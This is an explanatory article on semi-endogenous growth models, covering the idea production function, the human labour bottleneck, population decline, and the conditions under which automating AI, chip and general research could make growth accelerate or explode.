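# The human labour bottleneck in semi-endogenous growth models, and what automating research would change

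## Ideas, researchers and growth rates: the background

Semi-endogenous growth theory is a branch of economics that attributes rising living standards to the work of researchers. In its models, researchers find ideas, ideas make the economy more productive, and each further percentage gain in productivity takes more research than the last. Lasting growth therefore needs a research workforce that keeps growing. In the standard versions, people do all the research and investment cannot produce more people, so population growth limits long-run economic growth. This limit is called the human labour bottleneck. Artificial intelligence (AI) could ease it because investment can produce more machines, including machines that do research.

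Jones (2021) notes in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* that income per person in the United States has grown by around 2% a year for the past 150 years, enough to raise it roughly twentyfold. The theory tries to explain how the growth rate has stayed so steady, and economists also want to know whether it will last.

### Why an idea differs from a machine

*Endogenous Technological Change* (Romer, 1990) described technology as a nonrival, partially excludable good. A good is rival if one person's use of it prevents someone else from using it at the same time, as with a machine or an hour of a doctor's time. Ideas are nonrival. Jones (2019), in *Paul Romer*, a review of Romer's Nobel-winning work, gives the example of oral rehydration therapy, the discovery that a few cheap minerals, salts and a little sugar, dissolved in water in the right proportions, save children who would otherwise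 die of dehydration. Each child needs a separate packet of salts, but the same recipe works for any number of children. Technology is partially excludable because patents or secrecy can keep others from using an idea for a while, which gives firms a reason to pay for research.

Because ideas are nonrival, a firm can double the output of a computer factory by building an identical factory and hiring identical workers, without inventing the computer again. Doubling the physical inputs is enough to double output, so a firm that also improves its ideas will more than double it. Economists call this increasing returns to scale.

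Suppose output equals the technology level, A, multiplied by the number of workers. Income per worker then depends only on A. With A at 10, 100 workers produce 1,000 units, or 10 each, and 200 workers produce 2,000 units, still 10 each. Doubling A raises income to 20 each, whether there are 100 workers or 100 million. Physical equipment, by contrast, has to increase with the number of workers. A million office workers need a million computers, but somebody has to write the spreadsheet program only once.

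Income per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, not the number of ideas per head. That stock depends on research effort, R, which is all the research work done by people or machines. Worldwide research effort is usually the relevant measure, since ideas cross borders. Luxembourg's growth, as Jones notes, does not come only from the discoveries of its own researchers.

### Measuring the technology level

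Economists cannot count ideas directly, so they infer A from the output that labour and capital do not account for. They usually measure this with total factor productivity (TFP), an index of real output divided by an index of combined labour and capital inputs. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total factor productivity, 2025* (2026) reports that private nonfarm businesses' output rose 2.6% in 2025 and their combined inputs rose 1.7%, so TFP grew 0.8% (the figures do not subtract exactly because of rounding). Over 2019–25 TFP grew 1.0% a year.

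Because TFP is what remains after subtracting everything else, it includes any errors in those other estimates. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) points out that TFP estimates vary with the model used. For instance, an economist who attributes more of past growth to better schooling has less left to attribute to ideas.

In models of AI research, A has a narrower meaning. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses it to mean the efficiency of AI algorithms, which is higher when training a model to a given level of capability takes less computing power. On one simple version of this measure, the training time required to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. TFP grows by about 1% a year. A therefore stands for two quantities that grow at very different rates, and an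 estimate for one need not hold for the other.

### The idea production function

The equation at the centre of the theory links the rate of new ideas to research effort and to the ideas already found:

dA/dt = δ · R^λ · A^(1−β)

- **dA/dt** is the speed at which the technology level rises.
- **δ** is a constant that sets how productive research is overall.
- **R** is research effort.
- **λ** (duplication) sets how much extra progress comes from more people working in parallel. If λ is one, twice the effort gives twice the progress. If λ is one half, twice the effort gives only about 41% more, because researchers repeat each other's work or get in each other's way.
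- **β** (ideas getting harder to find) sets how strongly past progress slows further proportional progress.

The role of β is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which turns the left-hand side into a percentage growth rate:

(dA/dt) / A = δ · R^λ · A^(−β)

If β is zero, as Romer assumed in 1990, A drops out of the right-hand side and a research staff of constant size produces the same percentage growth for ever. If β is above zero, a constant staff produces slower growth as A rises, so keeping the growth rate up takes more and more research. Jones built his 1995 model on this second assumption, and in it long-run growth is proportional to population growth.

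Computer chips provide a worked example. The number of transistors that fit on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2010, a steady growth rate of 35% a year. Jones reports that the research effort behind those gains rose 18-fold over roughly the same period. If β were zero and λ were one, the growth rate should also have risen 18-fold, but it stayed flat. With λ at one, a flat growth rate requires R to rise in step with A^β. Twenty doublings in forty years raised A about a million-fold, so 18 is roughly 1,000,000^β, and β is about 0.2. For the US economy as a whole, Jones puts β near 3, again with λ at one. At that value, each time A doubles, the next percentage point of growth requires eight times as much research.

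The notation varies between papers. Jones often writes φ for 1−β, so Romer's assumption becomes φ = 1, the figure for chips becomes φ = 0.8 and the figure for the whole economy becomes φ = −2. When φ is positive, past discoveries help researchers add the next unit of A, even though the next *percentage* gain is harder to get. When φ is negative, past discoveries make even the next unit harder to add.

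The letter r stands for different quantities in different papers. Erdil and colleagues use it for the returns to research, the ratio λ/β, which is the number of doublings of technology gained for each doubling of cumulative research effort. For chips, λ is 1 and β is 0.2, so the ratio is 5. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses r for an exponent, which he sets to 1 + λ − β for AI research. With the same values for chips, this exponent would be 1.8. Both quantities rise above 1 when λ exceeds β, so a reader who confuses them will often be right about whether growth accelerates but wrong about how strongly.

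### Kinds of growth

Much of the argument about AI and growth depends on how a quantity behaves when its size affects how fast it rises. The simplest example is a quantity y that starts at 1 and follows dy/dt = y^p. The exponent p is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1% change in another. Here, a 1% rise in y raises dy/dt by about p%.

| Time | p = 0 | p = ½ | p = 1 | p = 2 |
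|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.9 | 2.10 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 1.99 | 2.24 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 7.39 | no value |

When p is zero, y gains the same amount in every period. For any p below one, y keeps rising without limit, but its percentage growth rate falls towards zero. Cunningham and colleagues call this regime "fizzling out", which can mislead because progress never stops.

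When p = 1, y grows exponentially. Its percentage growth rate is constant, so it takes the same time to double at every size. Economists call this a knife-edge case because even the smallest departure of p from 1 eventually produces a different kind of path.

Above one, growth is superexponential, meaning that the percentage rate keeps rising. In the last column of the table, the first doubling takes half a unit of time, the second a quarter, the third an eighth, and so on. These times add up to one, so y passes every finite number before time 1. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity.

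Superexponential growth does not always end in a singularity. Ord gives the example dA/dt = A log(A), where the percentage growth rate, log(A), rises for ever but slowly enough that A remains finite at every date. Superexponential growth and growth that ends in a singularity coincide only for simple powers such as y^p, which modellers commonly use.

Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to reach infinity. Physicists treat a singularity in a model as a sign that some effect the model omits must take over before that point, and he suggests reading growth models the same way. Such a model could still describe a long stretch of growth before it fails.

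These cases apply to the idea production function because, when research effort is constant, A follows an equation of the same form with p equal to 1−β. Whenever β is above zero, p is below one, and a fixed number of researchers produces ever slower percentage growth. Something else must then sustain steady growth of 2% a year, and in semi-endogenous models it is a rising R.

### Balanced growth and scarce inputs

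On a balanced growth path, every variable in a model grows at a constant exponential rate, which may be zero. In the idea production function, this happens when research effort rises just fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Technology then grows at r times the growth rate of research effort. With the economy-wide figures above, r is one third, so research effort would have to grow 3% a year to keep technology growing at 1%.

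Economists use the balanced growth path to separate long-run growth rates from levels. If a country permanently raises the share of its workers in research, its technology grows faster for a time and reaches a permanently higher level than it otherwise would have, but the growth rate eventually returns to its previous rate. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026) presents a recent model of this type, in which population growth drives long-run growth, while saving and research intensity mainly affect levels. The paper also shows that the innovation process can generate instability, so an economy with a balanced growth path may not settle onto it.

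Long-run growth depends on whether inputs are accumulable, meaning that investing output can raise their stock. Machines are accumulable because a society that consumes less of its output this year can have more machines next year. People are not accumulable in this sense, and semi-endogenous models usually take population growth as given. Accumulation alone does not guarantee lasting growth. Jones recalls Robert Solow's finding from the 1950s that accumulating capital brings diminishing returns, as when a second computer on the same desk adds less than the first.

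How much a scarce input matters depends on how easily something else can replace it. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, the percentage change in the ratio in which a firm uses two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. For a parcel company, σ between drivers and vans might be one half, since a van is of little use without a driver. If drivers' wages rose 10% relative to the cost of vans, the company would then cut its ratio of drivers to vans by only about 5%. If the vans could drive themselves for most of the route, σ would be far higher and the company would cut many more drivers.

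When σ is below one, the scarce input caps total output however plentiful the other becomes, but there is no such cap when σ is one or above. For example, in the standard formula with equal weight on both inputs and σ at one half, a company that keeps its drivers fixed and buys ten times as many vans delivers about 1.8 times as many parcels. However many vans it bought, it would never deliver more than twice the original number.

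Research has so far required people, whose number investment cannot increase, as well as inputs that investment can supply, such as laboratories and computers. Jones raises the possibility that machines could replace people in producing ideas, which the mathematician I. J. Good imagined in 1965 as an "intelligence explosion". This raises the question of what would happen to growth if research effort no longer depended on the number of people.

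## Theory: why growth depends on the number of human researchers

In Romer's 1990 model, the growth rate rises with the amount of research, so a growing population makes economic growth accelerate. Growth in rich countries did not accelerate this way during the twentieth century. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, changed the model to fit that record. The result is the standard semi-endogenous model, in which long-run growth is proportional to population growth.

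*Growth and Ideas* (Jones, 2004) traces this result to models that Edmund Phelps and William Nordhaus published in the 1960s. Neither was quite sure how seriously to take it, and Nordhaus called it a "peculiar result".

### Deriving the long-run growth rate

Write g for the growth rate of technology. The idea production function gives

g = (dA/dt) / A = δ · R^λ · A^(−β)

Suppose that people do all the research and that their number grows at a constant rate n. Then R^λ grows at the rate λn and pushes g up. Meanwhile A^β grows at the rate βg and pulls g down. The percentage rate at which g itself changes is the difference between the two:

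(dg/dt) / g = λn − βg

On a balanced growth path g is constant, so the left-hand side is zero and

**g = λn/β**

The economy also tends towards this rate. If technology grows faster than λn/β, ideas become harder to find too quickly for the growing workforce to offset, and growth slows. If technology grows more slowly, the growing workforce more than offsets the rising difficulty, and growth speeds up.

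If β = 3.1, close to the figure of 3 that Jones reports for the US economy, and λ = 1, a research workforce that grows 1% a year raises technology by about 0.32% a year in the long run. For technology to keep growing 1.3% a year, the number of researchers would have to grow about 4% a year, doubling every 17 years and multiplying 56-fold in a century.

The 1.3% is Jones's rough figure for US productivity growth since the 1950s. He expresses it in labour-augmenting units, as if technology made only workers more effective, not machines. The more common measure is based on technology raising the output of labour and capital together, and gives a smaller number for the same progress.

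### What a fixed number of researchers can achieve

If the research workforce stops growing, n is zero and the equation for g becomes (dg/dt)/g = −βg. Growth now slows every year. To find out how far technology gets, take the equation (dA/dt) / A = δ · R^λ · A^(−β) and multiply both sides by A^β:

A^(β−1) · dA/dt = δ · R^λ

The right-hand side is constant because R is constant. The left-hand side is the rate of change of A^β, divided by β. So A^β rises by the same amount every year, in a straight line. With A₀ and g₀ for the starting level and growth rate, the solution is

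A^β = A₀^β · (1 + β·g₀·t)

g = g₀ / (1 + β·g₀·t)

The table uses β = 3.1, λ = 1 and initial growth of 1.3%, and sets the starting level of technology at 1.

| Years | Growth rate, fixed researchers | Technology, fixed researchers | Technology, steady 1.3% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.30% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 25 | 0.65% | 1.25 | 1.38 |
| 50 | 0.43% | 1.43 | 1.92 |
| 100 | 0.26% | 1.68 | 3.67 |
| 200 | 0.14% | 2.04 | 13.5 |

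The growth rate halves in about 25 years. After a century, technology is 1.7 times its starting level, compared with 3.7 times under steady growth. Technology takes about 190 years to double and another 1,600 to double again.

Technology grows without limit on this path, so "stagnation" is too strong a word. In *When economic growth is less than exponential*, Groth, Koch and Steger (2009) argue that economists too often treat exponential growth and complete stagnation as the only possibilities, when a range of regular paths lies between them. One of their examples is Jones's model with zero population growth. An economy's place in that range depends on β. With β at 0.2, the figure for computer chips, growth starting from 1.3% a year would take about 385 years to halve.

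### Why laboratories and computers do not remove the limit

Researchers also use equipment, and investment can supply more of it. To include it, let research effort combine capital K and labour L:

R = K^γ · L^(1−γ)

Here γ is capital's share in research. A value of 0.1 means that 10% more equipment raises research effort by about 1%. Suppose that ordinary output also uses capital and labour, with a labour share of 0.6, and that A multiplies the whole of output.

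On a balanced growth path capital grows as fast as output, and both grow at g/0.6 + n. The division by 0.6 appears because better technology raises output, some of that output becomes new capital, and the new capital raises output again. Research effort then grows at n + γ·g/0.6. With λ at one, βg must equal this rate, so

g = n / (β − γ/0.6) = n / (3.1 − 0.17) = n / 2.93

Without capital the answer was n/3.1. For a workforce growing 1% a year, equipment raises technology growth from 0.32% to 0.34%.

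Capital adds so little because its feedback is weak. A 1% improvement in technology eventually raises output and the capital stock by about 1.7%, but only a tenth of that, 0.17%, reaches research effort. The same improvement makes the next 1% gain 3.1% harder to get. Capital alone could make growth explode only if the feedback outweighed this added difficulty, which requires γ to exceed β times the labour share. Here γ is 0.1, and β times the labour share is 1.86. Because γ is a share and cannot exceed 1, no amount of laboratory equipment would be enough at these values.

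More equipment also does little to make up for a fixed research workforce. If capital grows in line with output, technology after a century is 1.71 times its starting level instead of 1.68.

The size of the effect depends on how the model describes research. Jones leaves capital out of research for simplicity but mentions an alternative, the "lab equipment" approach, in which research uses up units of ordinary output. Better technology then raises research effort directly as well as through capital, and the same values of β and the labour share would give growth of n/1.43, about twice as fast. However, an economist who measured research effort in units of output would also infer a different β from the same history. Growth would still be proportional to n and would still fade if the workforce stopped growing.

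### Why more research and more schooling give temporary gains

Moving more workers into research raises growth only temporarily, because the research workforce grows faster than the population only while its share of all workers is rising. Once the share stops rising, βg is larger than λn, so growth falls back towards its old rate. With β at 3.1, doubling the research share eventually makes the level of technology about 25% higher than it would otherwise be, but leaves fewer people to produce other goods.

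How long the gain lasts depends on β. Jones considers an economy where technology is growing at 2%, against a long-run rate of 1%. Half of the excess growth disappears in 14 years if β is 3, but takes 203 years to disappear if β is 0.2.

Better education works in a similar way. If each year of schooling makes a researcher 5% more productive, twenty years raise a researcher's productivity by a fixed multiple. Once everyone has twenty years of schooling, the gain grows only if people study for longer, and the length of a human life limits how long they can study.

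Robert Lucas's 1988 model avoids this limit by assuming that people add to their skills in proportion to the skills they already have, so the quality of researchers can grow forever. Jones finds essentially no evidence for this assumption. It would require a child whose parents have twice as much education to learn twice as much from each hour in school. It also implies that countries with more schooling should grow permanently faster, but the United States did not outgrow other countries in the twentieth century despite its high levels of schooling.

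These level effects can still dominate for decades. Jones splits US growth in income per person since the 1950s, about 2% a year, roughly as follows:

| Source of growth | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| Rising education | 0.5 |
| More of the population in work | 0.2 |
| Better allocation of workers and capital | 0.3 |
| A larger share of workers in research | 0.7 |
| Population growth | 0.3 |

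On this accounting, more than 80% of recent growth came from sources that must eventually run out. If they ran out and nothing replaced them, growth would fall to about 0.3% a year. Rising education and research intensity had already led Jones (2002), in *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas*, to conclude that the US economy was far from its steady state.

Jones acknowledges that the split is a rough calculation. Nobody has a firm figure for the gains from better allocation. The division between research share and population follows from assuming that the labour force grows 1% a year and that a 1% increase in researchers eventually raises income by a third of 1%. Official statistics probably also miss some research, such as the work of starting a new kind of firm.

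The world may also be far from running out of potential researchers. Fewer than 10 million people worldwide work as full-time researchers, one or two in every thousand. Jones can imagine that number rising three- to sevenfold as China, India and other countries develop, which would eventually raise income by 44% to 91%. He also cites an estimate by Jean-Felix Brouillette that removing the barriers facing women inventors could add up to 0.3 percentage points a year to US growth over the next century. The human labour bottleneck therefore limits growth in the very long run but need not slow it much in the next few decades.

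### What happens if the population shrinks

Unlike a fixed workforce, a shrinking one can do only a finite amount of research. If the number of researchers falls 1% a year for ever, the total work they do equals what today's workforce would do in 100 years. In the example with β at 3.1, λ at one and initial growth of 1.3%, technology therefore approaches 1.68 times its present level but never passes it. A fixed workforce reaches that level after a century and continues to higher ones.

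Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, calls this outcome, in which living standards level off while the population shrinks towards zero, the Empty Planet. He starts from 1% growth and a population falling 1% a year. With two plausible pairs of values for the idea production function (β = 3 with λ = 1, and β = 2 with λ = ¾), income per person ends 60% to 90% above its current level. Even under Romer's assumption that β is zero, income per person stops rising, though only after a gain of about 170%.

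The premise is plausible because women in high-income countries have fewer than two children on average, too few to keep a population constant without immigration. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, uses the same theory to argue that stagnating growth is a highly plausible outcome of slower population growth. Davidson also considers explosive growth driven by AI plausible.

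Jones discusses a model by Hiroaki Sasaki and Keisuke Hoshida in which income per person keeps growing as the population shrinks, because each remaining person has more capital. The model assumes that capital never wears out. In practice capital loses perhaps 3% to 5% of its value a year, while populations shrink by 1% a year or less, so capital per person would not keep rising.

Birth rates may also recover, because groups with large families make up a growing share of any population in which other families are small. Jones accepts that a broader study would have to consider this. When families in his model choose how many children to have, the outcome depends on policy as well as preferences. A society that adopts the best policy early enough can have a growing population and rising incomes for ever, but after a long enough delay even the best policy leads to the Empty Planet.

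### Romer's alternative: steady growth from a fixed workforce

In Romer's model, by contrast, a fixed number of researchers can sustain steady growth. The total stock of human capital, meaning people's education and training, is constant, and so is the amount that goes into research. Growth continues because each researcher's productivity rises in proportion to the stock of ideas. An engineer today produces more new designs than an equally educated engineer did a century ago, because there are more existing designs to draw on. A permanent increase in the human capital devoted to research therefore raises the growth rate permanently.

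Romer acknowledged that unbounded growth in his model is "more like an assumption than a result", because it depends on researchers' productivity rising in exact proportion to A, the stock of existing ideas. If productivity rose less than proportionally, skilled people would move from research into manufacturing as A grew, and growth would slow. He kept the assumption partly because it simplified the mathematics and partly because he saw no evidence in recent history that research opportunities were diminishing.

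With β at zero and λ at one, the growth rate rises as the workforce grows. If the population grows 1% a year, the growth rate doubles about every 70 years, from 2% to 4% and then to 8%. Economists call this a scale effect on growth. *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models* (Jones, 1995) found it inconsistent with the historical record.

### Spreading research across more products

In the late 1990s several economists tried to remove the scale effect while keeping Romer's other conclusions. *Growth Without Scale Effects* (Young, 1998) is a leading example. In these models a larger economy has more product lines, and each researcher improves only one. An economy with 100 researchers and 10 product lines has 10 researchers on each. If the population doubles, it has 200 researchers and 20 lines, with 10 researchers on each, so every product still improves at the same rate.

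This explains how research could expand so much without raising growth, and it makes the human labour bottleneck much weaker. With a constant population, the 10 researchers on each line keep improving their product at a steady percentage rate for ever. Moving more workers into research raises that rate permanently. *Scale Effects, An Error of Aggregation Not Specification* defends this approach by arguing that the early models went wrong in making the returns to knowledge depend on the resources of the whole economy.

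Jones (1998), in *Growth*, replied that the result depends on two coincidences. First, β must be exactly zero within each product line, as in Romer's model. Second, the number of product lines must rise in exact proportion to the population. If it instead rises with the population to a power b that is below one, the number of researchers per line increases as the population grows, and growth accelerates as in Romer's model. If b is above one, the number of researchers per line falls until the products stop improving, and the only remaining growth comes from new varieties, at a rate proportional to population growth.

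The objection that the rival models depend on a coincidence matters less over a century than over an infinite future. If β were 0.05 instead of zero, the growth rate from a fixed workforce would take about 1,500 years to halve, and Romer's model would be an excellent approximation for any practical purpose. If b were 0.9, a tenfold increase in population would raise the number of researchers per line by only 26%. Jones concedes that the rival models should fit well if the true values are close to the special values they assume, and writes that only measurement can settle which class of models is best.

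The empirical estimates favour semi-endogenous models. Product-variety models are consistent with ideas getting harder to find across the whole economy, since they predict that total research will rise without faster growth. But they require β to be near zero within each product line. Jones reports estimates ranging from 0.2 for computer chips to 6 or 7 for corn and soybeans, which are hard to reconcile with this.

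Critics can also accuse semi-endogenous theory of relying on a special assumption, because it needs a population that grows in proportion to its size. Jones answers that people do reproduce in proportion to their numbers, as dividing cells do, whereas nothing comparable makes new ideas arrive in exact proportion to old ones. This argument justifies a constant percentage rate of population change, but it doesn't show that the rate is positive. If women have fewer than two children on average, the population shrinks exponentially.

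## Theory: what changes when AI supplies the research labour

If AI systems did the research instead of people, companies could add researchers by buying computer chips, and better software would let the same chips do more research. Progress in AI would then feed back into research effort. Whether this feedback accelerates growth depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find.

### The case of full automation

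Take research whose only aim is to improve AI software. Let C be the computing power that runs the AI researchers, and let A be software efficiency, the amount of research work they do per unit of computing power. Research effort is effective compute:

R = C · A

Putting this into the idea production function gives

dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

and dividing by A gives the growth rate:

g = δ · C^λ · A^(λ−β)

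With a fixed human workforce, the exponent on A in the growth rate is −β, so each improvement slows the next. When AI supplies the research labour, each improvement also adds research effort, so the exponent becomes λ−β. If computing power stays constant, growth accelerates when λ is larger than β, or equivalently when r = λ/β exceeds one. *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, from the research group Epoch AI, gives the same condition for A to reach infinity in finite time.

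Suppose λ is one and software efficiency takes 12 months to double the first time. The table shows how many months each later doubling takes, with a fixed human staff for comparison.

| Doubling | AI researchers, β = 0.5 (r = 2) | AI researchers, β = 1.25 (r = 0.8) | Fixed human staff, β = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| Second | 8.5 | 14.3 | 28.5 |
| Third | 6.0 | 17.0 | 67.9 |
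| Fourth | 4.2 | 20.2 | 161 |
| Fifth | 3.0 | 24.0 | 384 |
| All five | 33.7 | 87.4 | 654 |

At β = 0.5, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.5, or 1.41, so the next doubling takes 0.71 times as long. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the model reaches a finite-time singularity after 12/(1 − 0.707), or about 41 months.

At β = 1.25, each doubling takes 1.19 times as long as the last, so software keeps improving without limit but at a falling percentage rate. Five doublings still take only about seven years with AI researchers, compared with 54 years with the fixed human staff.

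These figures hold computing power constant, which Epoch AI calls a conservative assumption. If C grows at a steady rate c and r is below one, the growth rate of software settles at

g = λc / (β − λ)

When AI supplies the research labour, growth in computing power replaces population growth as the source of long-run growth. The formula g = λn/β also changes, because better software lets the same computing power do more research. Software efficiency now grows λ/(β − λ) times as fast as computing power in the long run, which is four times as fast when λ is 1 and β is 1.25. If computing power doubled every two years, software efficiency would eventually double every six months. An AI research workforce can therefore sustain rapid exponential growth even when its returns are too low for an explosion.

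### Why self-improvement need not explode

Good argued in 1965 that a machine far better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. It could build a better machine, which could build another better one, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Davidson, Halperin and colleagues describe in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* how Jones and two co-authors re-examined this claim in 2019, using an equation in which a machine's capability affects how fast that capability grows. In this equation, growth fades if returns are decreasing and explodes if they are increasing.

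The β = 1.25 case shows where Good's inference fails. Each improvement makes the AI researchers more productive, as Good assumed, and helps them make further improvements. Progress still slows, because the difficulty of finding the next improvement grows faster than research effort. In this model, self-improvement leads to an explosion only if its returns, r, are above one, so the measured values of r, covered in a later section, are important.

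Economies just above and just below the threshold would be hard to tell apart in the first few years. Davidson and colleagues note that an economy just above it may need many decades to reach the singularity. Suppose again that λ is one and the first doubling takes a year. With β at 0.95, just on the explosive side, software improves about 4,100-fold in ten years and the singularity comes after 29 years. With β at 1.05, software improves about 420-fold in ten years and the singularity never comes. Steady yearly doubling would give a 1,024-fold improvement over the same ten years.

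A process with r below one can also produce a burst of progress if automation suddenly adds many researchers. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* estimates that probably fewer than 10,000 people work on frontier AI research, and that existing data centres could supply the equivalent of millions of engineers if AI models matched a mid-level engineer.

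A much smaller jump, in which automation multiplies research effort by ten, would cut the doubling time of software efficiency from 12 months to 1.2 months. With λ at one and β at 1.25, progress would then slow, but software would improve 10,000-fold before the doubling time returned to 12 months. That would take about 57 months, during which steady yearly doubling would have improved software only 27-fold. These numbers ignore any limits on experiments and on how efficient software can become, so they probably overstate the burst of progress. Still, finding that r is below one would not alone rule out several years of very fast progress.

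### Three feedback loops

The loop described so far runs entirely through software. AI systems find a better algorithm, which lets them do more research on the same chips and find the next algorithm. This loop needs no new factories, so it could run faster than the other loops.

However, AI researchers also need computing power for experiments, and better software may not reduce that need much. Epoch AI warns that, in that case, the simple model overstates the case for a software explosion. Suppose these experiments have a weight of 0.6 in research effort, so that doubling software efficiency raises effort only by a factor of 2^0.4. The condition for acceleration then becomes 0.4 · r > 1, and even an r of 2 is too low.

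Epoch AI also observes that software and hardware have historically improved at similar rates, possibly because better hardware lets researchers try more complex algorithms, some of which turn out to be more efficient. If software progress depends on hardware in this way, the software loop could stall when the supply of chips stops growing.

A separate feedback loop runs through chip design. AI systems design chips that do more computation per dollar, and companies use these chips to run more AI systems that do research. Companies have to manufacture and install each new generation of chips, so this loop is likely to be slower.

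In the remaining loop, AI workers produce goods and services, and companies spend part of the income on more chips, which run more AI workers. Companies can also spend the income on research. 80,000 Hours gives the example of a chip that costs about $2 an hour to run and does the work of a professional. It might earn $20 or even $200 an hour, which would give companies a strong reason to buy more.

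80,000 Hours sees signs that this is already happening, since frontier AI companies have increased their computing power about three- to fourfold a year and their revenue four- to fivefold. These figures fit the argument but are weak evidence for it. Better algorithms also increased revenue, and the companies have raised hundreds of billions of dollars from investors, so past sales did not pay for all the chips.

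Investment alone can make growth fast without making it accelerate. If AI and robots can do every job, twice as many machines working in twice as many factories produce about twice as much output. Reinvesting a constant share of that output then gives steady exponential growth. The growth rate rises only if something else improves, such as the machines' software, the chips or the general level of technology. 80,000 Hours suggests that the feedback loops through chips and robots might take five to twenty years to transform the economy, compared with months for the loop through software.

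### How partial automation changes the economy

AI is unlikely to take over every task in every sector at once, so a model of these loops has to allow for partial automation. Davidson and colleagues use a method from a model that the economist Joseph Zeira published in 1998. It divides the work in a sector into many tasks and lets machines do a share f of them, while people do the rest. With M for AI labour and L for human labour, the total work done is

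M^f · L^(1−f)

If f is 0.2, doubling AI labour raises the total by 15%, doubling human labour raises it by 74%, and doubling both doubles it. Automating more tasks raises the exponent on AI labour and lowers the exponent on human labour by the same amount.

In the wider economy, output also depends on ordinary capital such as buildings and vehicles. Suppose that labour's share is 0.6 before AI and capital's is 0.4. Automating a share f of labour tasks then moves 0.6 · f of the weight from people to machines:

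| Labour tasks automated | Weight on capital and AI | Weight on people |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 20% | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| 50% | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0 |

Investment can increase everything in the middle column. At a weight of 0.40, diminishing returns stop investment from sustaining growth on its own. As the weight approaches one, diminishing returns weaken, and better technology can offset what remains of them. Growth can therefore explode before machines do every task.

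This result depends on assuming an elasticity of substitution of one between tasks. With a lower elasticity, the tasks still done by humans limit total output, as the next section explains.

### The condition for explosive growth

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, combine all three loops in one semi-endogenous model. The economy produces goods and also carries out research on AI software, on computer chips and on general technology. From here on, A is the general technology level and S is software efficiency. H is the computing power that a dollar of chip spending buys. AI labour is then

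M = S · H · spending on chips

Each sector has its own automated share (fY for goods production, fS for software research, fH for chip research and fA for general research), and each kind of research has its own returns (rS, rH and rA). Growth becomes explosive when

**fY + fS·rS + fH·rH + fA·rA/(labour share) > 1**

The terms come from tracing the effects of a 1% rise in AI labour in every sector until each sector has adjusted.

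- In goods production, output rises by fY%. The direct effect is smaller, 0.6 · fY%, because labour tasks have a weight of only 0.6. But some of the extra output becomes ordinary capital, which raises output again and brings the total to fY%. If companies spend a constant share of output on chips, AI labour then rises by fY%.
- In software research, effort rises by fS%. The returns to research turn this into an fS·rS% improvement in software, which raises AI labour by the same percentage.
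- In chip research, the same steps give an fH·rH% rise in computing power per dollar.
- In general research, technology improves by fA·rA%. Output rises by that amount divided by the labour share, again because better technology leads to more capital, and the extra output pays for more chips.

The sum of the four terms is the further percentage increase in AI labour that the original 1% produces in the next round. If the sum is 0.5, the original 1% leads to another 0.5%, then 0.25%, and so on, for a total of 2%. If the sum is above one, each round adds more than the one before. When software research is fully automated and nothing else is, the condition for this reduces to rS > 1, the same threshold as in the simple software model.

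Increasing returns require a 1% increase in AI labour to lead to a further increase of more than 1%. Davidson and colleagues describe this more loosely, as a dollar spent on running AI returning more than a dollar of output. That description could mislead, because profitable investments return more than a dollar even when the economy is growing steadily.

The loops strengthen each other because they all draw on the same AI labour. Suppose the software term is 0.6 and the chip term is 0.3. By itself, the software loop multiplies an initial gain in AI labour by 1/(1 − 0.6), or 2.5, and the chip loop multiplies it by 1/(1 − 0.3), or about 1.4. Together, their terms sum to 0.9, so they multiply the gain by 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10. Better software provides more AI researchers to design chips, and the new chips run more AI researchers to improve software. If automated goods production adds another 0.2,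 the sum reaches 1.1 and growth explodes, even though none of the loops could cause an explosion alone.

Research with high returns contributes most to the sum. In the earlier example with r at 0.8, full automation of software research leaves the sum 0.2 short of the threshold. Automating 20% of goods production would close the gap, and so would automating 4% of chip research if its returns are 5, the historical figure. That figure comes from decades when people did most of the work, and it may not hold for future chips.

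The condition does not give a date. Each round takes time, and Ord argues that growth can reach a singularity only if the length of a round rapidly approaches zero. Forecasting with the model also requires estimates of every f and r. A later section covers the calibrated thresholds and simulated dates with the other forecasts.

### An economy without better software or chips

The condition is easiest to work through when software and chips never improve. AI labour then grows only when companies spend more on chips, and the condition becomes

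fY + fA·rA/(labour share) > 1

With λ at one and β at 3.1, rA is 0.32. Dividing by a labour share of 0.6 gives 0.54, which is the most that automating research can contribute to the sum. For the sum to reach one, about 46% of labour tasks in goods production must be automated as well. If automation advanced equally in both sectors, the threshold would be 65% of tasks in each.

The next table shows long-run growth in total output below the threshold, with a population that grows 1% a year.

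| Research tasks automated | Goods tasks automated | Sum of the terms | Long-run output growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0 | 1.5% |
| 100% | 0% | 0.54 | 2.2% |
| 100% | 20% | 0.74 | 3.0% |
| 100% | 40% | 0.94 | 9.6% |
| 100% | 50% | 1.04 | no steady rate |

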